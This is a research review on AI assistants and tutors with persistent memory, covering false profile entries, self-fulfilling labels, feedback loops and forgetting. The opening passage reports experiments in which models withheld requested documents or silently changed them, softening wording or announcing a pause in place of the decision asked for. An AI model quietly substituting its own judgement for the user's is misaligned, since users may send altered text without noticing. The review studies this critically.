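Of the 197 documents the models delivered, 71 contained changes the executive hadn't asked for, mostly apologies or softer language. In 36 of the 90 responses in the second scenario, the models wrote an email that announced a pause or delay instead of a decision to stay private. In another 45, they withheld the email. Substitution is harder to notice than refusal, and in Yang's later experiment with people, most who received a substituted letter sent it.

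Besides showing what the executive was like, the conversation contained facts and arguments about Alex, some of them the model's own. A model might have objected because of the arguments alone. Yang therefore examined the 49 responses in which the model withheld the document and asked the executive to explain or reconsider. Forty-six cited something specific to the executive. Of these, 44 cited something he had said or committed to earlier, and only 11 generalised about his habits or tendencies. So the experiment is better evidence that models hold users to their past statements than that they act on a judgement of character.

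The study also didn't test memory across sessions. The only history was one recent conversation, which the model could read in full. A months-old line in a profile might influence a model less, or it might influence it more because the doubts and qualifications around the original remark would be gone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since, and the six models tested differed too much to safely assume that the newer ones behave the same way.

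### The case for treating people differently

A profile is meant to give people different answers. A good tutor would explain fractions differently to a struggling ten-year-old and an engineering student, and in the Kenyan trial, children in both halves of the class gained when schools grouped them by level. Gupta and colleagues accept that simpler English may help students who know little of it, but they object that the models used it because of a student's background, with no evidence of how well she read.

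Objections can also be good advice. If an executive has argued for an hour that Alex had to go and then asks for a letter inviting him back, a good colleague would ask what had changed. Yang therefore counted a document as delivered even if the model voiced concerns before or after it. When the executive explicitly asked for an opinion, the models gave one that drew on the conversation in 268 of 270 runs. GPT-5.5 wrote every document about Alex and then gave such an opinion every time, so an assistant can remember the conversation, disagree and still do what the user asks.

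For Yang, the main question is whether the user has authorised the assistant to keep acting on past information. One of the 118 reports came from a programmer who had told an assistant not to write complete code because he wanted to learn to write it himself. When he later asked for complete code anyway, the assistant refused, and he was delighted. Relying on the user's authorisation works for adults who set their own rules, but less well for a learner, who may not know that she is getting easier work and might well ask for it after a bad week.

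In *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Zewe quotes Shomik Jain as saying that there are many ways to personalise a model without making it overly agreeable. For instance, an assistant could choose examples from a user's own work and still tell her plainly that her argument fails.

### A test for a lowered ceiling

These defences justify adapting to the learner, but not every kind of adaptation. A tutor's entries may be false, so a fair way to judge an adaptation is by how much it would harm the learner if the entry behind it were wrong. That harm is usually small for adaptations that can be reversed and large for those that close off options.

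A developer could measure this by giving the tutor the same learner's work with "weak at mathematics" in the profile, with "average at mathematics", and with no entry. Repeating each version many times would separate the effect of the entry from the normal variation in a model's answers. Three comparisons would then show whether the entry lowers the ceiling on what she can learn:

- Whether she reaches the same final problem. With the low entry, she might take six steps instead of three to get to an equation with fractions on both sides. If the lesson stops at one-half plus one-quarter, the tutor has lowered the ceiling.
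- Whether the answers are as correct and complete. The wording can be simpler, but she should hear about the same mistakes, including mistakes of reasoning, and get the same warnings.
- Whether good work changes what comes next. If she solves three hard problems in a row, or asks for harder ones, the tutor should move her up as quickly as it would without the low entry.

On this test, the essay feedback in Tan's study seems to limit what students can learn, because those with a low label received less feedback on their arguments. The wrong answers in Poole-Dayan's study clearly fail. The reading-level results are ambiguous, since short sentences can still teach a whole topic. The ECNUClaw rule to lower the difficulty would pass if the companion soon raised it again. The rule against correcting errors directly is riskier, because a pupil might never find out what she got wrong.

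*Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI tutor responded to each mistake by asking questions until the student reached the right answer. Students learned more on the skills they practised and were less frustrated, though they spent nearly twice as long practising. Personalised explanations of their errors did not detectably improve learning over generic ones. The tutor that asked questions gave more help to whoever was struggling at that moment, without needing a lasting judgement of any student's ability.

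The test could count it against a tutor when a learner with an exam on Friday skips the hardest topic, even though the learner may be right to do so. It would also pass a tutor that gives everyone the same poor lesson, and it measures only what the tutor provides. None of these studies makes all three comparisons on a tutor with persistent memory, so there is good evidence that labels can change what models give people, but little evidence on how often a stored entry limits how advanced the material is in the products learners use.

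## Whether people come to fit the profile

Easier work makes a false entry in a learner's profile come true only if the learner ends up knowing less as a result. Researchers have studied this link in AI systems less than any other, and some of the best evidence comes from school test reports, targeted advertisements and a state database of pupils at risk of dropping out.

A person can come to fit a profile by accepting what the system gives her, by changing her view of herself, or by losing a skill or an option that the system never offered. She needs some hint of what the profile contains to change her view of herself, but she can lose a skill without one.

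### Accepting what the system offers

In a third study, Yang tested what people do when an assistant gives them something other than what they asked for. In July 2026, 360 American adults played an investor with $10,000 in a startup. They chose their main reasons for backing it and worked with an AI assistant on a letter urging others to invest. Sixteen days later in the story, the lead investor withdrew $6,000. All participants then chose to pull out completely, signed a statement explaining why, and asked the assistant for a letter cancelling the investment. The assistant followed a script throughout and gave each participant one of six responses at random.

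| Assistant's response | Sent a cancellation letter | Sent a suspension letter | Sent nothing | Said at the end that they wanted suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the letter as asked | 88.3% | 0% | 11.7% | 43.3% |
| Questioned the decision, citing the participant's main reason for investing | 46.8% | 0% | 53.2% | 64.5% |
| Questioned the decision without citing that reason | 55.0% | 0% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
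| Asked whether the participant wanted its view first | 60.7% | 0% | 39.3% | 57.4% |
| Openly objected, citing the earlier conversation | 59.6% | 0% | 40.4% | 59.6% |
| Wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing this out | 11.7% | 75.0% | 13.3% | 70.0% |

Three-quarters of the people who got the substituted letter sent it. They could read it in full before sending, and anyone who said it should announce an exit received a corrected version. They also felt little pressure, rating the assistant's attempts to change their mind at 2.4 on a seven-point scale, about the same as people whose assistant had done as they asked (2.6).

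Of the 45 people who sent the suspension letter, 34 said afterwards that they wanted suspension. This suggests that people came round to the assistant's version, though 43.3 percent of the 60 people whose assistant simply complied also ended up wanting suspension. At least 19 of those 60 must have sent a cancellation letter and then said they wanted suspension, so preferences in this imaginary story were not very firm. Yang also asked about preferences only after the letters were sent. Some participants may have missed the change, while others may have noticed it and agreed, or justified it to themselves later.

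The assistant's knowledge of the participant made no detectable difference. Fewer people sent a letter when the assistant cited their own reason for investing than when it questioned the decision without citing it, but the 8-point gap could easily be chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people accept a finished product that differs from their request, but little evidence about whether they come to fit an assistant's profile of them. With a tutor, acceptance alone could be enough to make a learner fit the profile. A learner who asks for harder problems and gets only slightly harder ones is less able to notice the mismatch than Yang's investors, who had one letter to check, because she would have to know what a hard fractions problem looks like.

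People can also adapt to a forecast that never changes. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants played five rounds of a game, taking either one box or two while an AI predicted their choice. In the standard version of this game, known as Newcomb's problem, one box always holds a small sum, and the other holds a large sum only if the player was predicted to take that box alone. For some participants, the AI predicted two boxes every time. Fewer of them took one box as the rounds went on, so the prediction became more accurate even though the AI had not improved. When the AI always predicted one box, choices stayed about the same.

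The paper presents this as evidence that AI predictions influence how people reason, but the standard payoffs offer a simpler explanation. A player whom the AI expects to take both boxes finds the large one empty and soon learns to take both. People can come to fit a forecast without believing it if the forecast determines which choice earns more. Similarly, a learner whose tutor sets only easy problems has little reason to practise hard ones.

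Personalisation doesn't always make people more willing to take a chatbot's advice. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. The chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations in one group, a summary of a long questionnaire about the user in another, and no personal information in the third. After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing to take the advice than the third group. There were no earlier conversations to summarise at that point, so the cause may have been the instructions to personalise, which the chatbots in both groups shared. Willingness to take advice then rose in every group.

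At the end, participants did a task in which the AI suggested unusual uses for a household object. The personalised groups accepted impossible suggestions no more often than the others. People whose chatbot had memory accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but this was one of many exploratory comparisons and could be due to chance.

Akbulut and colleagues cite work suggesting that recommender systems, which choose films, posts or products for each user, can shape people's preferences over time as well as follow them. They also review experiments on personalised persuasion by AI, which had mixed results. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring political arguments to a person's background or opinions had only a small effect, compared with changing the model's size, training or rhetorical strategy. Sandra Matz and colleagues found that messages matched to people's psychological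 profiles were more persuasive than generic ones. Both results concern persuading people of a chosen message, which is easier than changing what they are good at.

### Changing one's view of oneself

Advertisers label people without meaning to. In four studies, *An Audience of One* (Summers, Smith and Reczek, 2016) found that people treat an advertisement chosen based on their online behaviour as a description of themselves and adjust their self-image to match.

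Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) describes an experiment in which 188 students browsed the web for ten minutes and then saw the same advertisement for a restaurant serving "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". Some heard that their browsing had triggered the advertisement, some that their age and gender had, and some heard no explanation. Students who heard that their browsing was the reason were more likely to say that the advertisement implied they had sophisticated tastes in food, and to say they would buy a voucher for the restaurant. In another experiment, people who believed their browsing had triggered an advertisement for a "green" product later gave more often to an environmental cause.

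The effect depended on the label being plausible. Advertisements for outdoor equipment had no effect on people with no interest in the outdoors. Absurd profile entries may therefore have less effect, but a learner would readily believe "weak at mathematics" after a week of wrong answers. On the other hand, "sophisticated" and "green" are flattering labels, and people may resist an insult more than a compliment. Buying a voucher is also much easier than becoming better or worse at algebra.

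School tests provide evidence on more important outcomes. Papay, Murnane and Willett (2011), in *How Performance Information Affects Human-Capital Investment Decisions*, studied a mathematics test in Massachusetts that sorts pupils into four levels, called Warning (or Failing), Needs Improvement, Proficient and Advanced. The report sent home also gives the exact score, so the label adds no information. They compared low-income pupils in urban districts who scored just above a cut-off with those who scored just below it, using only cut-offs that had no official consequences for the pupils.

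Tenth-graders who narrowly earned "Advanced" instead of "Proficient" were 5.1 percentage points more likely to go to college. Among those who had said before the test that they did not plan to attend a four-year college, enrolment rose from about 39 to 49 percent. There was no clear change among pupils who already planned to attend one. In eighth grade, narrowly avoiding "Warning" raised later college enrolment by 2.1 points, an estimate just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Narrowly earning "Proficient" instead of "Needs Improvement" made no detectable difference in either grade, nor did narrowly earning "Advanced" in eighth grade.

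A gap between pupils with different labels can mean that the better label encourages pupils or that the worse one discourages them. To separate these effects, Papay and colleagues looked at pupils' earlier results. At the bottom of the scale, the label mattered for eighth-graders who had previously scored above "Warning", but not for those who had already received it. This suggests that an unexpectedly bad label discourages pupils. A learner with a decent record who has one bad week is in a similar position. Near the top of the scale, the pattern suggested that the better label encouraged pupils.

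Parents and teachers also see the labels, so they may cause some of the effect. Papay and colleagues argue that at least part of it comes from the pupils, because the effect depended on the pupils' college plans, which teachers are unlikely to know. Most classroom expectancy effects instead begin with what the teacher believes.

*The Effect of Test Score Performance Labels on Post-Secondary Educational Outcomes* (Brownstein, 2023), a larger study, found no evidence of a large effect on college outcomes. It used records on about 717,000 eleventh-graders in Michigan, whose reports also gave both a score and a label. A few estimates were statistically significant, but almost all of those changed when Brownstein compared pupils over a wider or narrower range of scores. The Michigan pupils were a year older and came from all backgrounds, which might explain why the results differed from those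 in Massachusetts. The Massachusetts result may also be partly luck, since only some of its several cut-offs showed an effect.

In the most direct test with an AI system, Akbulut and colleagues measured participants' self-efficacy before the first session and after the last, and neither form of personalisation affected it. But the chatbot had instructions to use only what people had stated and not to speculate, so nobody received the kind of inferred judgement a tutor might make. Five days of relationship advice, personalised or not, are also unlikely to change someone's general confidence.

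### When a low label does no harm

A bad label can also prompt people to act against it, as in Merton's "suicidal prophecy". Danish schools report third-graders' test grades to their parents. In *The impact of standardized test feedback in math*, Beuchert, Eriksen and Krægpøth compared children just above and below the thresholds between grades. According to Brownstein's summary, those who narrowly got the lower grade scored 0.06 standard deviations higher in mathematics three years later. Their parents may have responded by helping them more.

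*The Causal Effect of First-Time Academic Failure on University Dropout* (2026) similarly found that students who narrowly failed a course at the first attempt were less likely to leave university within one or two years than those who narrowly passed. However, failing has practical consequences beyond the label, and a student who has to retake a course may stay enrolled for that reason alone.

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System is the closest of these cases to a stored profile. From 2012 to 2023, it used more than 40 facts about each middle-school pupil to estimate the chance of graduating from high school on time, and labelled the pupil's risk of dropping out as low, moderate or high. School staff could see the labels online. The state wanted schools to help high-risk pupils first, so that fewer of them would drop out than the system predicted.

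Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared pupils on either side of the cut-offs between risk labels. Being labelled high instead of moderate risk raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (margin of error −2 to +11.6), and being labelled moderate instead of low risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to +7.1). Both ranges include zero, so the labels may have had no effect. But the first range makes it unlikely that the "high risk" label lowered graduation by more than about 2 points for pupils near the cut-off, which is evidence against a strong self-fulfilling effect.

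The system's scores were also too pessimistic. White pupils whose actual chance of graduating was about 80 percent typically received a score of around 35 percent. Thousands of pupils had a false low expectation on file and graduated anyway. However, staff mainly used the three labels and the ranking, and may have paid little attention to the scores.

One possible reason for the weak effect is that the label changed little in practice. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state never told schools how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what help pupils received. Another possible reason is that individual labels had little left to influence. Perdomo and colleagues found that information about a pupil's school and district predicted dropout nearly as well as the full set of facts, and that five schools accounted for 10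 percent of the state's dropouts.

The benefits of help and the harms of stigma may also have offset each other. Many pupils did not know that the labels existed. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Wisconsin students say their classmates were surprised to hear of the system, and call the words "high risk" unmotivating for anyone who is struggling. Experts interviewed for *Lost in Translation* (2022) warned that such systems can stigmatise students, who pick up cues about their ability from how others treat them even if nobody states the label. These are informed opinions, not measurements, but they suggest that people can sense some of what a profile contains even when it is hidden from them.

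### Losing what nobody offered

Being placed in the lower track could affect the Dutch pupils who started and stayed there even if they thought no less of themselves, because a missing course has the same effect on confident and discouraged pupils.

Even labels with no official weight can influence which courses people take. Brownstein cites a study by Christopher Avery and Joshua Goodman that found the "Advanced" label on the Massachusetts test made Black and Hispanic pupils 2.5 percentage points more likely to take Advanced Placement Calculus, a college-level course. A pupil who just misses the label and skips calculus will know less mathematics a year later than one who just earns it and takes the course. Their records will then show a real difference that barely existed when they took the test.

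Steering people by ability can also help them. In a Mexico City experiment by Matteo Bobba and Veronica Frisancho, which Brownstein also describes, some pupils from poor neighbourhoods took a practice entrance exam and learned their scores. High scorers became more likely to choose academic schools and low scorers more likely to choose vocational ones. On-time graduation was 8 percentage points higher than among pupils who did not take the exam. Unlike these real exam results, a false profile entry would send some pupils to the wrong school.

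Using an AI adviser may also narrow a person's options. After five days, people in Akbulut's study were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice, both when the chatbot had memory and when it had no personal information. A profile therefore did not cause the decline. But the decline could make a false profile more harmful, because a learner who stops asking teachers and friends loses the people most likely to tell her that the AI tutor is wrong. People whose chatbot used the questionnaire remained about as comfortable asking friends and experts as before, but it is unclear why.

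### What could reconcile these findings

Part of the disagreement probably comes from who sees the label. Pupils in Massachusetts read theirs in a report, while in Wisconsin the labels went to staff. The students in the restaurant experiment knew that the advertisement reflected their browsing. A hidden entry in a user model is more like the Wisconsin case, unless the tutor reveals it through a remark such as "let's keep this simple for you" or a sudden run of easy problems.

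The person must also find the label believable. The outdoor advertisements failed with people who knew they had no interest in the outdoors, and the Massachusetts labels had the most effect on pupils without firm plans for college. A learner who has always done well at school will probably dismiss a tutor's low opinion more easily than one who already suspects she is bad at mathematics.

Other information can protect a student, but only if she uses it. The Massachusetts pupils had their exact scores on the same page and still responded to the label. A school exam or a teacher's opinion may influence her more, because it is a separate judgement of her ability. An adult who studies alone with one AI tutor may have neither.

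The response also depends on how other people react to a low label. In Denmark it may have prompted parents to help, and in Wisconsin it was meant to bring extra support. A tutor that reacts to "weak at mathematics" by removing difficult material does the opposite. These conditions fit most of the results, though no experiment has varied them one at a time. They do not explain why Michigan differed from Massachusetts, since pupils in both states saw their labels and their scores.

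The learner with the bad first week is most at risk if the tutor's judgement shows in how it treats her, she already doubts herself, and nobody else tests her. Even then, she is more likely to be harmed by missing material than by losing confidence, because missing material can harm her whatever she believes.

### No long study of real users

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have followed real users of an assistant with memory for long enough to see whether they came to fit a false profile. The existing studies last days or weeks and measure other outcomes. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026), 24 university students had ten daily sessions with a conversational agent and rated things such as familiarity, enjoyment and how comfortable they felt sharing personal information.

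*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) followed people for 14 days as they used a companion that remembered earlier sessions. Participants found it slightly more helpful in the second week than in the first, and their opening accounts got about 3 percent shorter each day. If users of other assistants also write less over time, a system will have less new evidence about them just as its profile becomes established.

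Two weeks would be too short even to test a teacher's false expectation, since researchers usually measure those effects over a school year. A proper test would keep randomly assigned false entries in place for months. Researchers have already falsified people's records in a milder setting. In *Effects of Wearable Fitness Trackers and Activity Adequacy Mindsets*, 162 adults wore a watch for five weeks, and after the first week some of them saw step counts 40 percent too low or too high. A tutoring company could run a similar trial by introducing small errors into learners' recorded starting levels and correcting a learner's level as soon as they began to fall behind.

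## How the record comes to confirm itself

After an AI tutor wrongly records a learner as weak at mathematics, it keeps collecting evidence about her. Her later results could correct the entry or seem to confirm it. The outcome depends on how much weight the tutor gives new results, how much the entry has already affected them, and whether the tutor ever sets work that could prove the entry wrong.

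### How fast an error fades

Some simple arithmetic shows how the first two of these interact. The numbers are only an illustration, and they do not come from a real tutor. Suppose the learner's true level is 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, but after her bad first week the tutor puts her at 50. Call the profile's estimate m and her true level a. Because the tutor treats her as weaker than she is, a share β of the error shows up in each week's performance, y:

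y = a + β(m − a)

The tutor then moves its estimate part of the way towards the performance it has just recorded. The update rate, k, sets how far it moves:

new m = m + k(y − m)

If β is 0.15, the 20-point error takes 3 points off her performance in the first round, so she scores 67. A tutor with an update rate of 0.2 then moves its estimate a fifth of the way from 50 to 67, to 53.4. Substituting the first equation into the second shows that the error is multiplied by 1 − k(1 − β) every week. Here that factor is 0.83, so after ten weeks only 16 percent of the error is left and the estimate in her profile is about 67.

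With an update rate of 0.02, the factor is 0.983 and 84 percent of the error remains after ten weeks. The profile's estimate of her score is still about 53, although she has scored 67 or slightly more every week.

| Update rate (k) | Error left after ten weeks if β = 0 | If β = 0.15 | If β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11% | 16% | 35% |
| 0.02 | 82% | 84% | 90% |

In this example, slow updating does far more to preserve the error than the profile's effect on her performance does. When β is zero, the profile has no effect on her, but the slow tutor is still badly wrong after ten weeks, so lock-in can occur without any self-fulfilment. As long as the tutor keeps updating, the error eventually disappears unless β is 1, meaning that she performs exactly as the profile predicts.

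Perceptual bias can raise β because y is her performance as the tutor records it. Harsh marking therefore adds to any effect of the easier work.

A high update rate also makes the profile react more to chance, so the tutor is more likely to make too much of a single bad week. If her weekly scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points, the tutor's estimate will vary by about 3.3 points at a rate of 0.2, compared with 1 point at a rate of 0.02.

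Written profiles don't change in small steps like this, since each entry is either kept or removed. But in the memory pilot by Sun and colleagues, no model withdrew an inference in response to a later message that contradicted it, so the update rate for those entries was effectively zero.

### When the learner changes too

So far the learner's true level has stayed at 70, so correcting the profile would end the harm at once. But months of easy work could leave her knowing less than she otherwise would. We can model this by setting β to zero, so that she always performs at her true level, and letting that level move towards the profile by a share γ of the gap each week. The profile now rises and her true level falls until they meet. By then her level has permanently fallen by γ/(k + γ) of the original gap.

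If γ is 0.02 and the update rate is 0.2, her level drops by 9 percent of the initial error, or about 2 points, and meets the profile's estimate at 68. If the update rate is also 0.02, her level drops by 50 percent of the error and they meet at 60. Checking the profile against her test results will then show no error, even though she is 10 points below where she would have been.

With γ at 0.02, she loses 0.4 points to a 20-point error in the first week, which a parent or teacher would be unlikely to notice. Even at the slower update rate, she has lost only about 3 of the 10 points after ten weeks. A weak effect on the learner can still do serious damage if the tutor corrects its error just as slowly.

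The classroom estimates of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations measure only the total effect by the end of a school year, so they can't be used as values for β or γ. An effect of 0.15 could mean that β is 0.15 and the pupil will recover as soon as the teacher changes her mind. It could also mean that the pupil drifts by 0.45 percent of the gap each week, for 36 weeks, under a teacher who never changes her mind. Correcting the expectation is enough in the first case, but in the second the pupil must also catch up on what she has missed.

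### Evidence the tutor never collects

These calculations assume that each week's results contain information about the learner's true level, but results on easy work may not. If the tutor sets only simple fractions, a learner whose true level is 70 and one whose true level is 50 might both get nine out of ten. The tutor would have to set harder problems to tell them apart. Until it does, it has no evidence to correct its estimate, so however quickly it updates, it behaves as if its update rate were zero. In the version where the learner's level drifts, the level then eventually moves all the way to the tutor's mistaken estimate.

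Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* illustrates it with lending. A bank finds out whether the people it lends to repay, but never whether the applicants it turned down would have.

Overestimates of the learner are easier to detect than underestimates. If the tutor overrates her, it sets hard problems, and her wrong answers reveal the mistake. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) describes the same imbalance in predictions about patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. If doctors expect a good recovery, they continue treatment, and a wrong prediction becomes obvious. If they expect a poor one, they may withdraw life support. The patient then dies even if the prediction was wrong, so the outcome doesn't reveal the error.

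Some of these patients would have had a poor outcome anyway, while others might have recovered. The records don't distinguish the two groups, so Mertens and colleagues argue that even the correct predictions are no evidence that the test works. These hidden errors can also spread to new tests, which researchers check against the outcomes of past patients, including some who died because an older test gave a false result. Similarly, if a company trained a new tutor on an old tutor's records, the data would show that learners marked as weak almost never solve hard problems, even though the old tutor had never set them any.

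A tutor can recover missing evidence much more easily than a doctor can. Giving a learner one hard problem takes a few minutes, but continuing treatment to check a credible poor prognosis could leave a patient alive with an extremely poor quality of life.

Missing evidence can also hide improvement. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body for patients with at least a 10 percent chance of survival. If the technology improved enough to help the excluded patients, the hospital would not notice, because none of them would receive the treatment. Similarly, a learner could catch up on algebra at school without her tutor noticing if the tutor still sets only fractions.

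People's first impressions of each other have a similar problem. *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005) argues that bad first impressions last longer than good ones because we tend to avoid people we dislike and so learn little more about them. Bad impressions are more likely to change when people meet often whether or not they like each other. A fixed school syllabus could give a tutor a similar chance to correct a learner's profile, because it would bring the learner to harder topics whatever the profile contained.

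Nižnan, Papoušek and Pelánek, in *Exploring the Role of Small Differences in Predictive Accuracy using Simulated Data*, also point out a feedback loop in tutoring software between models of students and the data about them. The software's estimate of a student can determine which questions the student answers next, whereas a weather forecast does not change the weather.

### Forecasts that change results

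In machine learning, a prediction is "performative" if acting on it changes the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a customer to default and therefore charges her more interest, which makes default more likely. Companies usually retrain a model on newer results when their data changes, and the paper studies where this process ends when the model itself is causing the changes. It calls a model "performatively stable" if the model is the best fit for the results that its own use produces, so that retraining gives back the same model.

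"Performative Prediction" uses a biased coin to show how a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. The same arithmetic applies to an AI tutor that forecasts exam results. Suppose half the learners have a bad first week and half a good one. If forecasts had no influence, 30 percent of the first group and 70 percent of the second would pass the exam in June. Now suppose a forecast below 50 percent lowers a group's pass rate by a quarter of the gap, and a forecast above 50 percent raises it by the same fraction. Forecasting 30 percent for the first group lowers its pass rate by 5 points, to 25 percent. If the company retrains the model on that result, the forecast falls to 25 percent and the pass rate falls a little further. With repeated retraining, both settle at about 23 percent.

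| Forecast for learners with a bad first week | Share who then pass | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (right if forecasts had no influence) | 25% | 0.190 |
| 23% (stable) | 23% | 0.179 |
| 10% (lowest error) | 20% | 0.170 |

The last column measures how far forecasts are from results, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. A forecast of 10 percent has the lowest error, although 20 percent of the group pass. It scores best because it pushes the pass rate further from 50 percent, which makes individual results easier to predict. Learners with a good first week gain as much as the others lose. A company that chose between versions of a tutor by their accuracy in use could therefore favour the version that most widens the gap between the two groups.

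The stable forecast is also more worrying because a pessimistic forecast lowers results even when it is accurate, and no amount of retraining brings the pass rate back to 30 percent. A tutor that gives easier work to everyone with a below-average forecast might have this effect. In the first illustration, by contrast, a profile that matched the learner had no effect on her, so steady updating eventually led back to her true level.

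Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a stable model if small changes to the model have only small effects on people, and if the measure of error meets some technical conditions. Without these conditions, it may never settle. Their theory concerns models that make predictions about a whole population, while a user profile describes one person. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that researchers have a separate term, "outcome performativity", for a prediction's effect on an individual's outcome. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) explains that persistent memory can extend the cycle of observing, adapting to and influencing a user across sessions, even if the underlying model is not retrained.

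### Why accuracy is a poor safety check

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, by Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues, describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer, so it treats only those whom a model predicts will live longest. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore stops treating the patients who would have benefited, they die sooner, and the model becomes even better at predicting who will live longer.

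Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when this happens in a simple case, where doctors had previously treated either everyone or no one and the model divides patients into two groups. They show that the same change in accuracy can accompany benefit or harm to patients, depending on whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now. The same reasoning applies to the tutor. Suppose every learner used to get hard problems, and the tutor now withholds them from learners it expects to do badly. If its forecasts then separate strong from weak learners better than before, withholding the problems has harmed the learners it marked as weak. If the tutor instead gives those learners extra help and they catch up, its forecasts will separate the groups less well, and someone who looked only at accuracy might withdraw the tutor even though it was helping.

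Calibration, another common check, has a different problem. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 30 percent of the learners it gives a 30 percent chance of passing do pass. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after people start using it to make decisions, those decisions did not change the outcome. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only for people it did not affect.

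Real cases would be more complicated, since doctors and teachers already treat people differently before they use a model. But accuracy alone still can't show whether a model helps. To find out, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a randomised trial that gives the model to some carers and not others.

### A loop in simulated conversations

The most detailed evidence of such a loop in AI assistants concerns facts about users rather than their abilities. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) built 300 simulated users from American census records. Each had 24 attributes, such as age, occupation, citizenship and household size. Claude Sonnet 5 played the users. Each user had 80 sessions with an assistant and brought a different everyday request to each one. The researchers ran the experiment with four language models as the assistant.

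After each session, the assistant's model wrote a summary of what the user had said. In some runs, the assistant could read its earlier summaries during later conversations. Every five sessions, the same model tried to infer the user's attributes from all the summaries so far. By the end, it got about 59 percent right in the runs where the assistant could read its summaries and 53 percent in the others.

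Kaneko and colleagues traced the difference to the assistant's habit of bringing up what it had recorded. In one conversation, a user mentioned changing shifts. In a later session, the assistant assumed shift work in its advice, and the user went along with this and added a detail, which entered the next summary. The researchers call this a presupposition because the assistant tailors its reply to the attribute without stating it or asking about it. With memory, the assistant carried something forward from an earlier session in 38 percent of its replies. Users confirmed 28 percent of the attributes it brought up, corrected 5 percent and did neither for 66 percent. The summaries were supposed to include only what users had said, but they sometimes included assumptions that the assistant had made and the user had not corrected.

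Most of what the assistant carried forward was true, and assistants without memory made more unfounded assumptions. But false information appeared in about 3 percent of the replies from assistants with memory, and it often survived. Users corrected 31 percent of these errors, while 45 percent entered the next summary uncorrected. The model repeated 33 percent of them the next time it listed the user's attributes. When the researchers stopped users from stating their attributes, users corrected only 3 percent of the errors and the model repeated 52 percent.

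Refusing to discuss a subject did not protect these users either. After a refusal, the model was more likely to guess a sensitive answer. Its guesses about people without health insurance were correct 41 percent of the time after a refusal and 27 percent otherwise. Its guesses about people with insurance were correct 71 percent of the time after a refusal and 90 percent otherwise. The simulated users chose when to refuse, so other differences between the conversations may explain part of these gaps.

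To test whether the loop reinforces itself, the researchers continued the runs for ten sessions after the fortieth and edited the assistant's replies. They removed every mention, including presuppositions, of about a third of each user's attributes, chosen at random, and left another third alone. Users disclosed 37 per 1,000 of the edited attributes for the first time, compared with 58 per 1,000 of the untouched ones. The edits therefore prevented 21 new disclosures per 1,000 attributes, but would have prevented only about 9 if a mention affected only the user's next message. This means that a mention also makes later mentions and disclosures more likely. The gap between the real and predicted effects grew over the ten sessions, as expected if the loop reinforces itself. Kaneko and colleagues also compared several remedies and found that the best place to intervene was the assistant's replies.

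A small pilot with real people suggests the same. Eight adults each had 30 conversations about their own lives, half of them with the assistant's memory on. The researchers asked them not to state eight facts about themselves, such as their age and occupation. For every participant, the model inferred more of these facts for the first time with memory on than with it off, and the group totals were 31 and 7. Participants left 80 percent of the assistant's mentions of these facts uncorrected. The researchers did not record the participants' true details, so the pilot can't show whether false entries lasted.

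The simulation and the pilot measure what people disclose and which entries stay on record, but neither shows that anyone came to fit a profile. The simulated users' attributes never changed, so γ in the earlier illustration was zero by design. An assistant that assumes a learner is weak at mathematics might make her worse at it, whereas a wrong assumption about her age can't make her older. She may also find the assumption about mathematics harder to correct, because she knows her age but may not know whether a remark like "since fractions are hard for you" is true.

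## Forgetting: what deleting or expiring old information achieves

An AI tutor that never corrects the false entry "weak at mathematics" could still stop using it. Software can delete old information, let it expire or give it less weight, much as a new teacher gives a pupil a fresh start. These methods reduce the influence of true entries as well as false ones, and they provide no evidence of the learner's actual ability.

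### Ways of forgetting

| Method | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The profile's influence on one conversation | The whole profile, ready for the next conversation |
| Expiry date | An entry that reaches a set age | Anything the system wrote from the entry before then |
| Gradual down-weighting | Some of an entry's influence, and more as it ages | The entry itself, which the right request can still bring up |
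| Deleting one entry | That entry | Its source, and any summary that repeats it |
| Deleting an entry and everything derived from it | The entry and all its recorded descendants | Conclusions whose origin the system did not record |

AI memory research mostly uses gradual down-weighting, according to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026). An early example is MemoryBank, which borrowed the "forgetting curve" of the nineteenth-century psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus. Its memories fade with time, but the system reinforces important ones.

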